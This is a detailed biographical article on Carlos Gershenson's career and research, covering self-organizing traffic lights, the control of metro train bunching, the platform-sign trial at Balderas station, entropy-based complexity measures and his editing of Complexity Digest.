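# Carlos Gershenson: career and work, from Brussels to UNAM and Binghamton

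## Training in Mexico City, Sussex and Brussels, 1996–2008

Carlos Gershenson is a Mexican computer scientist who studies self-organizing systems, on subjects from abstract models of gene networks to city traffic. He took his doctorate at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) in 2007 and was a research professor at the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México (UNAM) from 2008 to 2023. Since then he has been a professor at Binghamton University in New York State.

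### Complex systems, self-organization and artificial life

A complex system is one whose parts interact so strongly that they are hard to study separately. In his doctoral thesis, *Design and Control of Self-organizing Systems*, Gershenson (2007) traced the term to the Latin *complexus*, "entwined", and used the stock exchange as an example. A rise in a share's price deters some buyers, which pushes the price back down, but it also attracts speculators who expect a further rise, which pushes it up. Both effects work at once and with varying delays, so nobody can work out next week's price by describing each trader separately. Complex systems also have properties that their parts lack. For example, a piece of gold has a color and can bend, but neither is true of a single gold atom. Gershenson calls this emergence, by which he means information present at one scale of description and absent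 at another.

A self-organizing system is one that people can usefully describe as producing a global pattern or function through the interactions of its parts, without a central controller. Gershenson gave a rough test for when this description is useful. If a supercomputer needs a week to solve a problem that changes once a year, central planning works. But if the problem changes every day, the answer is out of date when it arrives, and it makes more sense to let the parts keep adjusting to one another.

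Much of his early work is in artificial life, which studies life by building systems, in software, hardware or chemistry, that reproduce some of its properties. One of the field's standard models is the random Boolean network, a set of on/off nodes in which each node's next state depends on a few other nodes through a logical rule. The connections and rules are chosen at random and then stay fixed. The biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced these networks in 1969 as a model of genes that switch one another on and off. Ten nodes have only 1,024 possible joint states, so a network that follows a fixed procedure must eventually return to an earlier state, and from there it repeats itself. The state or cycle it settles into is called an attractor. Some networks stop changing almost at once, while in others flipping one node affects all the rest. Kauffman was most interested in the border between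 these two behaviors, the "edge of chaos".

### Mexico City and Sussex

In his curriculum vitae from early 2007, Gershenson García (his full surname) listed a degree in computer engineering from the Fundación Arturo Rosenblueth in Mexico City, where he studied from 1996 to 2001. During his degree he also took five semesters of philosophy at UNAM and worked as a research student under Jaime Lagunez at the university's chemistry institute. With Lagunez and Pedro Pablo González, he modeled the signaling networks inside cells. With González and José Negrete, he studied how a simulated agent chooses its next action when its needs conflict, for example when it is hungry but a threat is nearby. His engineering thesis, *Artificial Societies of Intelligent Agents*, grew out of this work on agents. In 1998 he also began writing for the science supplement of the newspaper *La Jornada*.

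He also began working on traffic early. In 1998 he wrote CRASH (Car and Road Automated Simulation in Hyperways), a simulation in which each car is a separate agent and no car stops at a crossing. The program won a prototype contest that year. He later worked on traffic lights, and his thesis, nine years after CRASH, cites the program in a remark that self-driving cars might make traffic lights obsolete in the far future.

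In 2001, Gershenson went to the University of Sussex for a master's degree in Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems on a scholarship from CONACYT, Mexico's science council. He trained in cognitive science there, and he credits Inman Harvey, Ezequiel Di Paolo, Chris Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark as influences. Cognitive scientists disagreed about whether cognition is basically the handling of symbols by rules, the activity of a neural network, or behavior that an agent's body and surroundings help to shape. For his master's thesis, Gershenson compared rival architectures by building them into simple simulated animals, or animats, in one virtual laboratory. He later concluded from this work that the debate over the "true" nature of cognition rests on a mistake. Someone interested in reasoning may do best with a knowledge-based model, and someone interested in adaptation with a behavior-based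 one. This conclusion is about choosing models for a purpose, so it doesn't depend on whether simple animats can explain how human minds work, which they could hardly do. The same idea runs through nearly everything he wrote in Brussels.

Gershenson also started working on random Boolean networks at Sussex. In Kauffman's version all nodes update at the same time, but genes have no common clock, and the timing of updates can change how a network behaves. Suppose two nodes copy each other, and one starts on and the other off. If they update together, they swap states forever. If they update one at a time, the first to update copies the other and the network stops changing. In a paper for the 2002 artificial life conference in Sydney, Gershenson classified the networks by whether all nodes update together and whether the updating order is fixed or random. A state in which every node's rule returns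 the node's current value persists under any updating scheme, but a cycle may not.

He continued this work in Brussels. In 2003 he published a "contextual" variant of the networks with Jan Broekaert and the physicist Diederik Aerts. In 2006 he published a study with Kauffman and Ilya Shmulevich of whether redundancy makes a network more robust by letting a copy take over if one element fails. Since 2001 he had also been a contributing editor of the newsletter *Complexity Digest*.

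### Brussels: when is a system self-organizing?

In 2002, Gershenson moved to the Centrum Leo Apostel, an interdisciplinary research center at the VUB. The title page of his thesis lists Bart D'Hooghe and Francis Heylighen as supervisors, and the acknowledgements add Aerts. Heylighen, who directed the university's Evolution, Complexity and Cognition group, regularly co-wrote papers with Gershenson. One of their first addressed how to define the subject.

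A common way to define self-organization is as an increase in order that no outside agent imposes. To measure order, researchers often use entropy, the uncertainty about which state a system is in. If state *s* has probability P(s), the entropy is

H = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

Entropy is zero when the state is certain and highest when all states are equally likely. On this definition, a system organizes itself when its entropy falls. In *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* (2003), Gershenson and Heylighen used a system with four detailed states, a1, a2, b1 and b2, to show that whether a system counts as self-organizing depends on the observer. The probabilities of these states change from 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. An observer may keep the four states separate or group them in pairs.

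| Grouping of the states | Entropy before | Entropy after | The system appears to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, b1, b2 kept apart | 1.72 | 1.97 | disorganizing |
| {a1, a2} and {b1, b2} | 1.00 | 0.97 | organizing |
| {a1, b1} and {a2, b2} | 0.72 | 1.00 | disorganizing |

The system is the same in every row. The fall in the middle row is tiny, but the argument holds for a fall of any size. In a more familiar case, a swarm, motionless agents scattered over a space start to gather. Their positions become more ordered, while their velocities, all zero at the start, become less ordered.

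They then asked how general this is. In a system that jumps between states with fixed probabilities, one can add up the probabilities of jumping into each state from every state. If the sum is one for every state, entropy can never fall. If it is above one for some state, probability tends to accumulate there, and entropy can fall, at least when the starting distribution is even enough. Nearly any system with an attractor belongs to the second kind. Whether to call the attractor "organized" is a further choice, which they illustrated with an example from the cyberneticist Stafford Beer. Ice cream melting on a table loses the order that matters to whoever wants to eat it, though a physicist may call its equilibrium with the room a kind of order.

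Calling a system self-organizing is uninformative if the term fits every system. Gershenson and Heylighen more or less accepted that it does: "Self-organization is a way of modelling systems, not a class of systems." Instead of a definition, they offered advice on choosing a description, which was to use the level at which the system's next state is easiest to predict. This keeps the choice from being arbitrary, but makes it depend mostly on prediction and usefulness, about which two people with different purposes can still disagree.

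### Satisfaction and friction

The thesis tries to turn this outlook into a method for engineers. The designer describes each part of a system as an agent with a goal, and gives it a satisfaction between 0 and 1 for how far it has reached that goal. The system as a whole has a satisfaction too, which depends on those of the parts; in the simplest case it is their average. Making each part as satisfied as possible does not always help the whole, because some parts gain at the expense of others. Gershenson therefore put the interactions at the center. Friction is the degree to which interactions between parts lower the satisfaction of the parts or of the whole system. Write σᵢ for the satisfaction of part *i*, S for that of the system, n for the number of parts and Δ for a change. The friction that part *i* causes is

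φᵢ = [−Δσᵢ − (n − 1)ΔS] / n

If one of five drivers gains 0.2 in satisfaction by pushing into a blocked junction, and the system's satisfaction drops by 0.1, the friction is (−0.2 + 4 × 0.1) / 5 = 0.04. A negative value usually means synergy, where one part gains and the others do too.

The thesis describes friction in words as a gain for one part that is outweighed by the losses to other parts. The formula matches this exactly only if ΔS is the average change among the *other* parts. If S is the average over all five drivers, the pushy driver's own gain counts nearly twice, and the other four must lose more than 0.45 between them before his gain of 0.2 counts as friction. The thesis needs little precision here because it treats the exact form of S as unknown for most real systems, but a designer who wanted to calculate with the formula would have to decide which average to use.

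The main premise, that less friction brings more satisfaction, is true by definition, as Gershenson himself says, so no test could refute it. It is useful because it directs a designer to look for a mediator, something that reduces conflict between the parts, as traffic lights do, or columns near the exit of a crowded hall. A mediator can work gently, by getting one side to give way or both to compromise, or it can constrain a troublesome part by force and, in the extreme, remove it. His list of ways to raise a system's satisfaction even includes exploitation, with slavery and colonialism as examples. The framework therefore measures how well a system meets the goals somebody has set for it, but not whether those goals are good.

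The method has five steps:

1. Representation: choose the parts, their goals and at least two levels of description.
2. Modeling: devise a control mechanism, preferably spread across the parts, that lowers friction.
3. Simulation: run the model, abstract versions first, and compare it with conventional solutions.
4. Application: try it in the real system, starting with a pilot.
5. Evaluation: measure it against what it replaced, and keep adjusting.

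A designer can return to an earlier step at any time, and in practice has to, because nobody can predict a complex system's behavior from its design. None of these steps is new, and in the thesis Gershenson claims novelty for the vocabulary, not the steps. He had done most of the work on two of his three case studies before he derived the method from them, so the case studies illustrate the method but do little to test it.

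The least developed case, from a 2004 paper with Heylighen, has no simulation. It concerns household devices that would learn how to interpret one another's messages, which devices to trust and which tasks to delegate. The second case is about bureaucracies and uses a model that Gershenson called a random agent network. Each agent needs answers from a certain number of others before it can finish a task, and handles incoming requests in order of arrival, so some agents build up long queues. Every 1,000 time steps, the program finds the agent with the longest average queue, picks the slowest of the agents that depend on it, and makes that one depend on the agent with the shortest queue instead. In networks of 15 agents with one dependency each, a few such changes were enough for randomly wired networks to finish more tasks than one in which every agent served the same number of others. With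 many dependencies per agent, they only matched it. The model includes no penalty for reorganizing.

### The traffic-light rule

Gershenson took his work on traffic lights further than his other cases. Engineers usually compute fixed timings for the traffic they expect, often as a green wave, in which successive lights turn green at the pace of a moving car. A car that falls behind the wave has to wait for the next one. In *Self-Organizing Traffic Lights* (2005), Gershenson argued that because traffic changes all the time, setting the lights is more a problem of adaptation than of optimization.

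His rule needs only local information. At every time step, the controller at each junction counts the cars within a set distance of the red light, moving or stopped, and adds that number to a running total. When the total reaches a threshold, the lights switch and the total resets to zero. In the thesis the threshold is 41 and the distance is eight car lengths, so a single car needs 41 steps to get a green light and a group of four needs 11. A lone car will therefore often wait until others join it, while a large enough group turns the light green before it arrives. Traffic gathers into platoons, and other platoons can cross in the gaps between them. The junctions exchange no messages, but the platoon released by one light triggers the next light when it approaches.

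In dense traffic this simple version fails because the counter fills almost at once and the lights switch too rapidly. Gershenson added a minimum green time of 20 steps, then a check to keep platoons together. If one or two cars are within four lengths of the green light, the controller lets them through before it switches. If there are three or more, it switches anyway, since otherwise a long platoon could hold the junction indefinitely. Gershenson reports that he found the basic rule through a programming error while testing something else, and the platoon rule by misunderstanding a suggestion from a colleague, Bart De Vylder.

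Gershenson tested the versions on a simulated grid of ten by ten one-way streets with between 20 and 2,000 cars, alongside a fixed cycle in which all lights switch together, a green wave, random timing, and a controller that switches once three cars are waiting. In light traffic the basic counting rule did best. At the highest densities the fixed cycle did best, because it keeps whole streets either moving or stopped and so jams less easily. In between, the platoon rule often reached a state in which no car stopped. This was an artifact of the simulation, in which cars leaving one edge of the grid came back in at the opposite edge, giving the platoons time to synchronize. The effect disappeared when Gershenson opened the edges, ran traffic in four directions and gave each car a one-in-ten chance of turning at a junction.

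The platoon rule did not keep its lead in this harder setting. Gershenson found average speeds about 30% higher than under the fixed timings, half as many stopped cars and a seventh of the waiting time. He made only one run for each method and density, so the general shape of the curves is more reliable than any single point. The waiting times also exclude cars queuing to enter the grid, and there would be many of these at high densities.

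### The Wetstraat and New England

Gershenson presented these results to the cabinet of Pascal Smet, the Brussels minister for mobility, in August 2005, and the region supplied data for a more realistic simulation of the Wetstraat (Rue de la Loi), a four-lane one-way avenue that carries heavy traffic toward the center. Seung-Bae Cools, an undergraduate whom D'Hooghe and Gershenson supervised, built the simulation. It used the hourly traffic counts for working days in 2004, which ranged from 120 cars in the quietest hour of the night to 5,270 between seven and eight in the morning. It also used the green wave then in operation, which had a 90-second cycle with 65 seconds of green for the avenue, 19 for the side streets and 6 for the changes.

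Cools, Gershenson and D'Hooghe, in *Self-organizing Traffic Lights* (2007), reported that the platoon rule cut the average waiting time to between 34% and 64% of its level under the green wave, depending on the hour, and to about half overall. An unobstructed trip takes about a minute and the green wave added roughly another, so halving the wait shortened the whole trip by about a quarter. The comparison somewhat favors the platoon rule, because its published figures come from the best settings the team found, while the green wave ran with the city's own settings. Still, the team found that the platoon rule did better over a wide range of settings, and tuning is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

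The thesis then estimates that shorter idling would save about 1,500 liters of fuel a day on this avenue, or about 550,000 a year. The yearly figure is too high because it applies working-day traffic to all 365 days.

The simulations show that junctions with no connection between them can coordinate through the cars alone, and that the rule outperforms the timing then used on a real street under the same simulated demand. They cannot show what happens when sensors miscount, when pedestrians and cyclists get in the way, or when a faster avenue attracts more drivers. The last possibility worried Gershenson enough that he urged any city adopting such lights to promote cycling, walking and public transport as well. No city had installed the system when he finished the thesis. He wrote that the only way to be sure was to try it, and he hoped for a pilot at a few Brussels intersections that year.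 Later, at UNAM, he refined the rule and extended the approach to public transport.

He defended the thesis on 2 May 2007, in a session that the Evolution, Complexity and Cognition group (ECCO) announced as part of its seminar series. The university issued a press release, and Gershenson wrote on his thesis page that the work received wide coverage in the Belgian and Dutch media, most of it about the traffic lights.

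From 2007 to 2008 he held a postdoctoral position with the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam at the New England Complex Systems Institute, in Massachusetts. In his thesis, he had already cited Bar-Yam's textbook on complex systems and recommended his multiscale analysis. This is a formal way to find the levels at which a system is worth describing, and to judge when the demands on an organization are too much for individuals and call for a hierarchy.

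## Research at UNAM, 2008–2023

Gershenson returned to Mexico City in 2008 as a research professor in the computer science department of IIMAS, UNAM's institute for applied mathematics and systems. He headed the department from 2012 to 2015 and led its Self-organizing Systems Lab. He also belonged to the Centro de Ciencias de la Complejidad (C3), UNAM's complex systems research center. He probably joined it between October 2009, when he published with IIMAS as his only affiliation, and June 2011, when he also listed C3. C3 staff later helped produce videos for his project in the Mexico City metro, and in 2018 he was planning a mobility app with the center.

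In 2015 and 2016 he held visiting posts at Northeastern University in Boston and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he worked in the Senseable City Lab. He was also affiliated with ITMO University in Saint Petersburg from 2015 to 2019. In 2022–2023 he was a visiting professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a center for complex systems research in New Mexico.

Much of his applied work in these years was on city transport. He was on the Mexico City team that won the 2014 Audi Urban Future Award, and in 2015 he received a Google Research Award for Latin America.

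### Why buses and trains bunch together

In *Why Does Public Transport Not Arrive on Time?* (2009), Gershenson and Luis Pineda, a colleague in the department, studied why headways, the time or distance between successive vehicles on a line, don't stay equal. If passengers arrive at random, equal headways give them the shortest average wait, because more people arrive during a long gap than during a short one. Gershenson and Pineda traced the problem to a feedback between delays and crowds. When a train falls behind, the gap in front of it grows, so more people gather at the next station, and letting them on delays the train further. The train behind it has few people to pick up, so it catches up. Eventually several trains travel together, the first one packed and the rest nearly empty.

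Overtaking doesn't fix bunching, because a bus that passes the full one then has to pick up the next crowd. Adding vehicles doesn't help much either, because they join the back of the bunch.

Gershenson and Pineda simulated a loop with five stations and trains that each held 50 passengers, who each took one time step to get on or off. With no restrictions, the trains always bunched. A minimum stopping time held back the fast trains but did not speed up the slow ones, so it failed once demand rose. Adding a maximum stopping time, after which a train leaves even if people are still waiting, kept the intervals between trains equal. But the best maximum depended on demand, and if it was too short, people piled up on the platforms. The last version adjusted the maximum according to the total number of passengers in the system. With eight trains, it at best cut passengers' delays to about a sixth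 of what they were without regulation.

### Beating equal headways

This method could preserve equal headways but not restore them, and it needed a count of everyone in the system. In *Self-Organization Leads to Supraoptimal Performance in Public Transportation Systems*, Gershenson (2011) replaced it with a rule that uses only local information. He took the idea from ants, some of which coordinate by leaving scent trails that fade. His "antipheromone" instead builds up steadily along the track until a passing train erases it, so its level at a station equals the time since the last train left, which a timer in the station could also measure.

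When a train stops, the rule works as follows:

1. The train lets its passengers off.
2. The controller counts the people waiting to board, up to a fixed limit.
3. It adds this count to the distance to the train behind, and compares the sum with the time since the train ahead left.
4. If that time is larger, the train leaves, even if people are still waiting.
5. If not, the train boards passengers and the controller checks again. If nobody is waiting, the train leaves at once.

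The model's trains cover one unit of distance per time step, so times and distances can be compared directly. Suppose the previous train left 32 steps ago and the next is 30 units behind. If one person is waiting, the train leaves, because 32 is more than 30 + 1, but if four are waiting, it stays and boards them.

Gershenson ran the simulation a hundred times at each level of demand. Equal headways gave the shortest waits on the platform, as theory predicts, but the new rule gave the lowest total delay over the whole journey. This does not contradict the theory, which covers only the wait at the station and treats the rest of the trip as fixed. To keep headways equal, trains sometimes have to stand idle with passengers on board. Under the new rule, people wait a little longer to board and then travel faster. Gershenson had wanted a rule that could restore regular headways from a bad start.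 The new rule did so, but he had not expected it to reduce total delay as well.

In *Improving public transportation systems with self-organization* (2017), Gustavo Carreón and his doctoral supervisors, Gershenson and Pineda, tested a modified rule on a model of Line 1 of the Mexico City metro. Under this rule, a train leaves once the time since the last train is at least the expected time until the next one arrives. They also modeled the metro's existing regulation, adjusting it until the spread of headways matched that of 299 headways they had measured from video. In the simulation, a 15-minute breakdown left the trains bunched under the existing regulation, while the new rule restored regular headways in about 50 minutes.

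They expected the rule to shorten average journeys by about 20% and headways by 25%. The second figure is too high because it compares the simulated rule, with an average headway of 110 seconds, with the real line, at 147. Their simulation of the existing regulation already averaged 132 seconds, so the rule itself accounts for a cut of about 17%. The 110-second headway also leaves too little time for stops. The model has 16 trains on a 19.5-kilometer loop and a top speed of 13 meters per second, so a circuit takes at least 1,500 seconds without stops. Trains 110 seconds apart complete it in 1,760, which leaves 13 seconds for each of the 20 stations, including braking. Metro staff told Carreón that a stop should take about 24. The quick recovery after a breakdown seems a better reason to try the rule than the shorter headways.

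The metro had not tried it by May 2018. Ramos (2018) reported in *Proyectan ampliar ascenso y descenso eficiente y renovar regulación de trenes* that the researchers had presented it to the metro, but that a cooperation agreement was still unsigned and elections were approaching. Gershenson told her that in his experience bureaucracy is often harder than science.

### Traffic lights near the optimum

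Gershenson also returned to the traffic lights he had studied in his thesis. In 2012 he and David Rosenblueth extended the model to junctions where more than two streets meet, and compared the results with a theoretical limit. His earlier counting rule had performed worse than a fixed cycle in the densest traffic. In dense traffic, the later version gives preference to the street with more free space beyond the junction. This makes cars less likely to enter a crossing they can't clear, which is how gridlock starts.

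In *Guiding the Self-Organization of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Gershenson (2020) explained how he and his colleagues set the limit. For each traffic density, they calculated the best speed and flow that a single isolated junction could achieve. If every junction in a network performs that well, coordination cannot improve the result. The rule reached this limit in light traffic, where no car stopped, and in medium traffic, where cars were crossing every junction all the time. At that medium density, a green wave already produced gridlock. The rule came close to the limit at other densities. This test is stricter than those in the thesis, which compared the rule only with other methods, but it was still done in simulation. Gershenson's group later ran the rule on networks of up to 10,000 junctions. His student Jorge Zapotecatl found, also in simulation, that lights using the rule would improve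 traffic more than making every car autonomous and keeping conventional lights.

### The trial at Balderas station

The train rule would need new equipment and the metro's agreement to let trains leave people behind. Changing how passengers board is cheaper, and according to *Self-organizing urban transportation systems* (2009), passenger behavior is the main cause of bunching in several systems. In Mexico City, people waiting to board crowded in front of the doors and collided with those getting off.

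*Modelos y simulaciones multi-escala de sistemas de transporte público* (Carreón Vázquez, 2018), the thesis from this project, first compared two remedies in simulation. One reserved some doors for getting on and others for getting off. This proposal won a prize from the metro in 2014, but passengers had to move through a packed car to reach the right door, and anyone could gain by ignoring the rule. The other used platform signs to keep waiting passengers to the sides of each door. With 80 passengers getting off and 80 getting on, the two flows collided if those outside waited less than 4.6 seconds. A well-timed wait cut the exchange time by up to 30% in heavy crowds.

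The team chose the signs and, on 3 and 4 December 2016, stuck 72 of them to the two Line 1 platforms at Balderas, one for every door of a nine-car train in each direction. Yellow lines and circles marked an exit lane in front of each door, and a black box on each side marked a waiting area. For the next two weeks, police and civil protection staff explained the scheme to passengers, and two cameras filmed the morning peak from six to ten on working days.

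Passengers did more than follow the signs. The team had expected loose groups in the waiting areas, but from the first day people formed two lines per door, with 30 or more in a line where there was room. They let others get off between the lines, then boarded in two streams. The lines held even when trains were late. They also formed on the opposite platform, which had signs but no staff.

Carreón measured the effect on time by going through the videos by hand and comparing days during the trial with 20 and 26 October, before the signs were in place. Most of the published figures come from a single trial day, 6 December.

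| Average per train | 20 October, no signs | 6 December, signs |
|---|---|---|
| Getting off and on | 16.0 s | 14.5 s |
| Closing the doors | 12.4 s | 9.3 s |
| Whole stop | 40.6 s | 54.1 s |

Compared with 26 October, when passengers took 17.1 seconds to get off and on, the times for exchanging passengers and closing the doors both fell by about 15%. The team based its reported reductions on these comparisons: 10–15% for exchanging passengers and 15–25% for closing the doors. However, trains spent longer at the station overall that morning. Carreón Vázquez attributes this to six trains that stood for more than 150 seconds because of problems elsewhere on the line. This is plausible, since the signs are very unlikely to have delayed the trains.

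The evidence that the signs saved time is weak. Boarding on 6 December took 1.5 seconds less than on the better October day, but the two October days differed by 1.1 seconds. There was no comparison station, and 6 December was only the second working day of the trial, when the signs were new and staff were there to enforce them. Carreón acknowledged that the comparison was not exhaustive. The evidence that the signs changed behavior is much stronger, because lines formed on both platforms as soon as the signs appeared, and nobody had seen such lines in this metro before.

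The team also estimated that the signs made room for about 5,000 more passengers in the morning peak. They assumed that 100 trains each saved four seconds, and that the total of 400 seconds was enough to run three more trains of 1,700 people each. The estimate requires the line to turn every second saved at one station into extra service, and nobody counted any additional trains.

### How far the signs spread

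The signs stayed after the trial. A year later most passengers at Balderas were still using them, according to Carreón Vázquez, and people had begun to queue at stations without signs. At one of these stations, Zapata on Line 12, the metro installed signs after a photograph of the queues circulated online.

On 1 May 2018, UNAM (2018) announced that the signs were permanent at 15 stations. Its list has only 11 names, and the total is 15 only if an interchange such as Balderas is counted once for each line with signs. This was still an expansion, and most of these stations are busy interchanges, where the signs should help most. At the same time, Gershenson said that passengers were lining up at Ermita, another Line 12 station without signs. He found it encouraging that such a small intervention had changed how people behaved. The signs are a good example of what he called a mediator in his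 thesis.

The 2018 count is a poor guide to the situation now, because the metro has since renovated Line 1, including the section from Balderas to Chapultepec. Mexico News Daily reported that section's reopening in *Four stations of Mexico City Metro’s Line 1 are now open*.

### Measuring emergence, self-organization and complexity

In his more theoretical work at UNAM, Gershenson continued his earlier attempt with Heylighen to measure organization with entropy. In *Complexity and Information* (2012), he and Nelson Fernández, who worked at the University of Pamplona in Colombia, proposed simple formulas for three terms that researchers often use loosely.

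They start from Shannon information, another name for the entropy H, and divide it by b, the number of bits read at a time, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The three measures are

E = H / b (emergence)

S = 1 − E (self-organization)

C = 4 × E × S (complexity)

In a long string of fair coin flips, read one bit at a time, half the symbols are ones. E is 1, S is 0 and C is 0. In a string of nothing but ones, the next symbol is certain, so E is 0, S is 1 and C is again 0. If about 11% of the symbols are ones, then

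E = −0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50

S is therefore also 0.50, and C = 4 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 1. The factor of 4 scales C so that its maximum is 1. The formula expresses an old intuition that a complex system lies between rigid order and pure disorder. Ricardo López-Ruiz and colleagues had proposed a similar product in 1995, which is low for both a crystal and a gas.

Emergence and self-organization are opposites here, although people usually find both in the same system. Gershenson (2024) argued in *Self-Organizing Systems* that they exclude each other only at the extremes. A completely random string has no organization, and a completely ordered one produces no new information.

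The name "emergence" is harder to defend. In the full formula, E is a process's output information divided by its input information, and the simple formula assumes a random input. A process that copies a random string unchanged therefore scores E = 1, the maximum, though it adds nothing. E measures variety well, but it doesn't show whether that variety is new, or absent at another scale as Gershenson's own definition of emergence requires.

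"Complexity" has a similar problem. The formula for single bits uses only the proportion of ones, so shuffling a string doesn't change its score. A string of independent random bits in which 11% are ones gets the highest possible complexity, although it has no structure.

One can look for structure by reading the bits in groups, but then the result depends on the size of the group. Read one bit at a time, 10101010 has E = 1. Read in pairs it is the same pair four times, so E = 0 and S = 1. The string goes from no self-organization to complete self-organization, and its complexity is zero both times. Gershenson and Fernández pointed out this sensitivity themselves and gave the information values of a 32-bit string at four group sizes. Putting those values into their formulas gives:

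| Bits per group | E | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The same string is thus fairly simple or almost maximally complex, depending on how its bits are grouped. This is partly because the string is short, since four groups of eight bits can contain at most four of the 256 possible values. They found that in a random string of about a million bits, E stayed close to 1 at all four group sizes. But length doesn't explain the result for 10101010, which behaves the same way however long it is. Grouping also doesn't lower the complexity of the random string with 11% ones, which stays at 1 for any group size if the string is long enough.

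Gershenson answers the problem of scale as he and Heylighen did in 2003, by saying that any such description depends on an observer. In the 2024 review, he accepted that self-organization is partly subjective and said that people who use the concept need to agree on a description. This answer is reasonable for comparing systems, because anyone who encodes two systems the same way can tell which has the higher C. But a value of C means nothing unless the coding is stated with it.

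## Complexity Digest, journals and the Complex Systems Society

Gershenson has worked on Complexity Digest, a free weekly newsletter about complex systems, since 2001 and now edits it. The newsletter is also the news channel of the Complex Systems Society, the field's international association. He is the Society's president for 2024–2027.

### How Complexity Digest works

According to Complexity Digest's *About* page, Gottfried Mayer and Dean LeBaron created the newsletter in the fall of 1999. Mayer, its first editor, had been in the field since his time at the early Santa Fe Institute. LeBaron, an investment commentator and a trustee of the institute, sponsored it. They wanted to connect complexity researchers across disciplines and countries, and to reach students, journalists and business people.

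The 19 March issue of Complexity Digest (2007), from Mayer's time, has 29 short excerpts from journals, newspapers and websites. One is about a map that sorts some 800,000 scientific papers into 776 groups by how often other papers cite them together. Another compares the American housing market to a sandpile that could collapse at any moment. Some excerpts carry the name of the person who submitted them. Submitting excerpts was presumably part of Gershenson's job as a contributing editor. The issue also lists further papers, 38 conferences and 25 sources of recorded talks, several of them on a server at Gershenson's university in Brussels.

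Contributors now submit items to Complexity Digest through Scoop.it, a website for collecting links by topic. In June 2013, the Digest's announcements topic included a blog on complexity in health care that a reader had suggested and a job advertisement that the Digest had selected. The stated aim is simply to collect online material about complexity science, so a lot depends on the editor's judgment. Two UNAM institutes, IIMAS and C3, publish the Digest, and the Complex Systems Society has sponsored it since 2014. Readers can get it by email or follow it on the web and social media.

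The Digest's readership is hard to estimate. Around 2007, LeBaron put it at "well over 10,000" a week in a notice reprinted in *Editor of the Complexity Digest ill with colon cancer*, but this figure is old and comes from the publisher. When Complexity Digest's *Elections* (2026) appeared on Scoop.it in February 2026, the counter for the announcements topic stood at 94,400 views. That is a running total of page views and excludes people who read the Digest by email.

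### From contributor to editor

The sources disagree about when Gershenson became editor-in-chief. His current web page, *Carlos Gershenson*, and the Complex Systems Society's *Prof. Carlos Gershenson* both give 2007. But his Brussels page, also titled *Carlos Gershenson*, still listed him as a contributing editor when he updated it after defending his thesis in May 2007. DeepAI's *Carlos Gershenson* lists him in that role until 2009. In a blog post early that year, Gershenson (2009) wrote that Mayer had died on 25 January and that he had "taken his position as editor".

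Both dates could be right, since Gershenson may have begun filling in for Mayer in late 2007 and taken over formally after Mayer's death. According to LeBaron's notice, Mayer was in Germany for several operations. Mayer predicted that he would be unable to compile the weekly editions for a few weeks, but LeBaron expected it to be longer. This is only the most likely explanation, because the Digest's own history gives no date for the change of editor.

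### What a reader finds there

A typical entry for a paper today has the title, abstract and a link, without comment from the editor. One entry from 2026 is for *SimPol*, in which Freire, Cha and colleagues simulated political polarization in 23 European countries. They used a 2016 survey to work out which beliefs tend to go together in each country. The simulated populations became more polarized when people held their beliefs rigidly and had little influence on one another.

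In the next entry, Lorenzo Betti and colleagues simulate a high school physics class whose students can work alone, with classmates or with generative AI. They found that access to AI can slow the growth of problem-solving skills and leave more students at the lower levels. The result depends on what the model assumes students learn when AI does part of the work. The entry has only the abstract, so readers have to open the paper to check the assumptions.

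Gershenson also announces his own papers. The same group includes a study he wrote with Cosimo Agostinelli and others, which compares survey answers with brain scans from the Human Connectome Project. People with more favorable social profiles reported more life satisfaction and a stronger sense of purpose. Their scans showed less interconnection, especially in the default mode network, a set of regions that is active when a person is at rest. In August 2024 Gershenson announced the preprint of his review of self-organizing systems, with the remark "maybe all my answers are wrong" in its abstract. He announced the review again in March 2025, after *npj Complexity* had published it without that remark in the abstract. An editor who promotes his own work has a conflict of interest, but it does little harm here, since the Digest doesn't rate the papers it lists and his name is on the entries.

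Delgado (2019) reported in *Carlos Gershenson gana premio por servicio a las ciencias de la complejidad* that the Complex Systems Society gave its service award to Mayer, LeBaron and Gershenson for the Digest. The award shows that colleagues valued the newsletter, but it is not an outside assessment, because the Digest was the Society's own news channel and Gershenson was on its council at the time.

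### Journals and books

Gershenson was book review editor of the MIT Press journal *Artificial Life* from 2004 to 2012. In his 2007 curriculum vitae, he also listed software reviews among his duties there, and he had been webmaster of the International Society of Artificial Life since 2002. He wrote some of the book reviews himself, including one in 2009 of *Reinventing the Sacred* by Stuart Kauffman, his co-author on random Boolean networks. Kauffman argues in the book that reductionism cannot deal with phenomena too complex to predict. Gershenson expected people to disagree with Kauffman's answers and thought the book's greatest contribution was its questions. Fifteen years later, he described his own review of self-organizing systems in much the same way.

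He and Tom Lenaerts also edited a special issue of *Artificial Life* based on a workshop they had organized at the 2006 artificial life conference. Gershenson (2008) announced the issue's publication in *Evolution of Complexity*. One paper, by Charles Ofria, Wei Huang and Eric Torng, was about how complexity evolves gradually while complex features emerge suddenly.

Gershenson was also "Complexity-at-Large Editor" of the journal *Complexity*, according to a copy of his web page in Syscoi's *Carlos Gershenson* (2018). He wrote a news column there that was similar to his work for the Digest. One column, *Complexity at large* (Gershenson, 2015), contains five pages of news items. He has been on the board of advisers of *Scientific American* since 2018.

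Two of the books Gershenson edited date from his years in Brussels. For *Complexity: 5 Questions*, he asked researchers about their personal experience and their views on the definition of complexity, its problems and the future of the field. The 24 contributors include the physicist Philip Anderson, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the philosopher Edgar Morin, as well as Kauffman, Heylighen, Bar-Yam and Mayer. Their range made the book better suited to showing where schools of thought differ than to settling on a definition, and Gershenson wanted readers to see both the agreements and the debates.

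*Worldviews, Science and Us: Philosophy and Complexity*, which Gershenson edited with Diederik Aerts and Bruce Edmonds, grew out of a session he had organized at a 2005 conference in Liverpool. He translated Morin's chapter from French. The chapter distinguishes "restricted" from "general" complexity.

### Two conferences in Cancún

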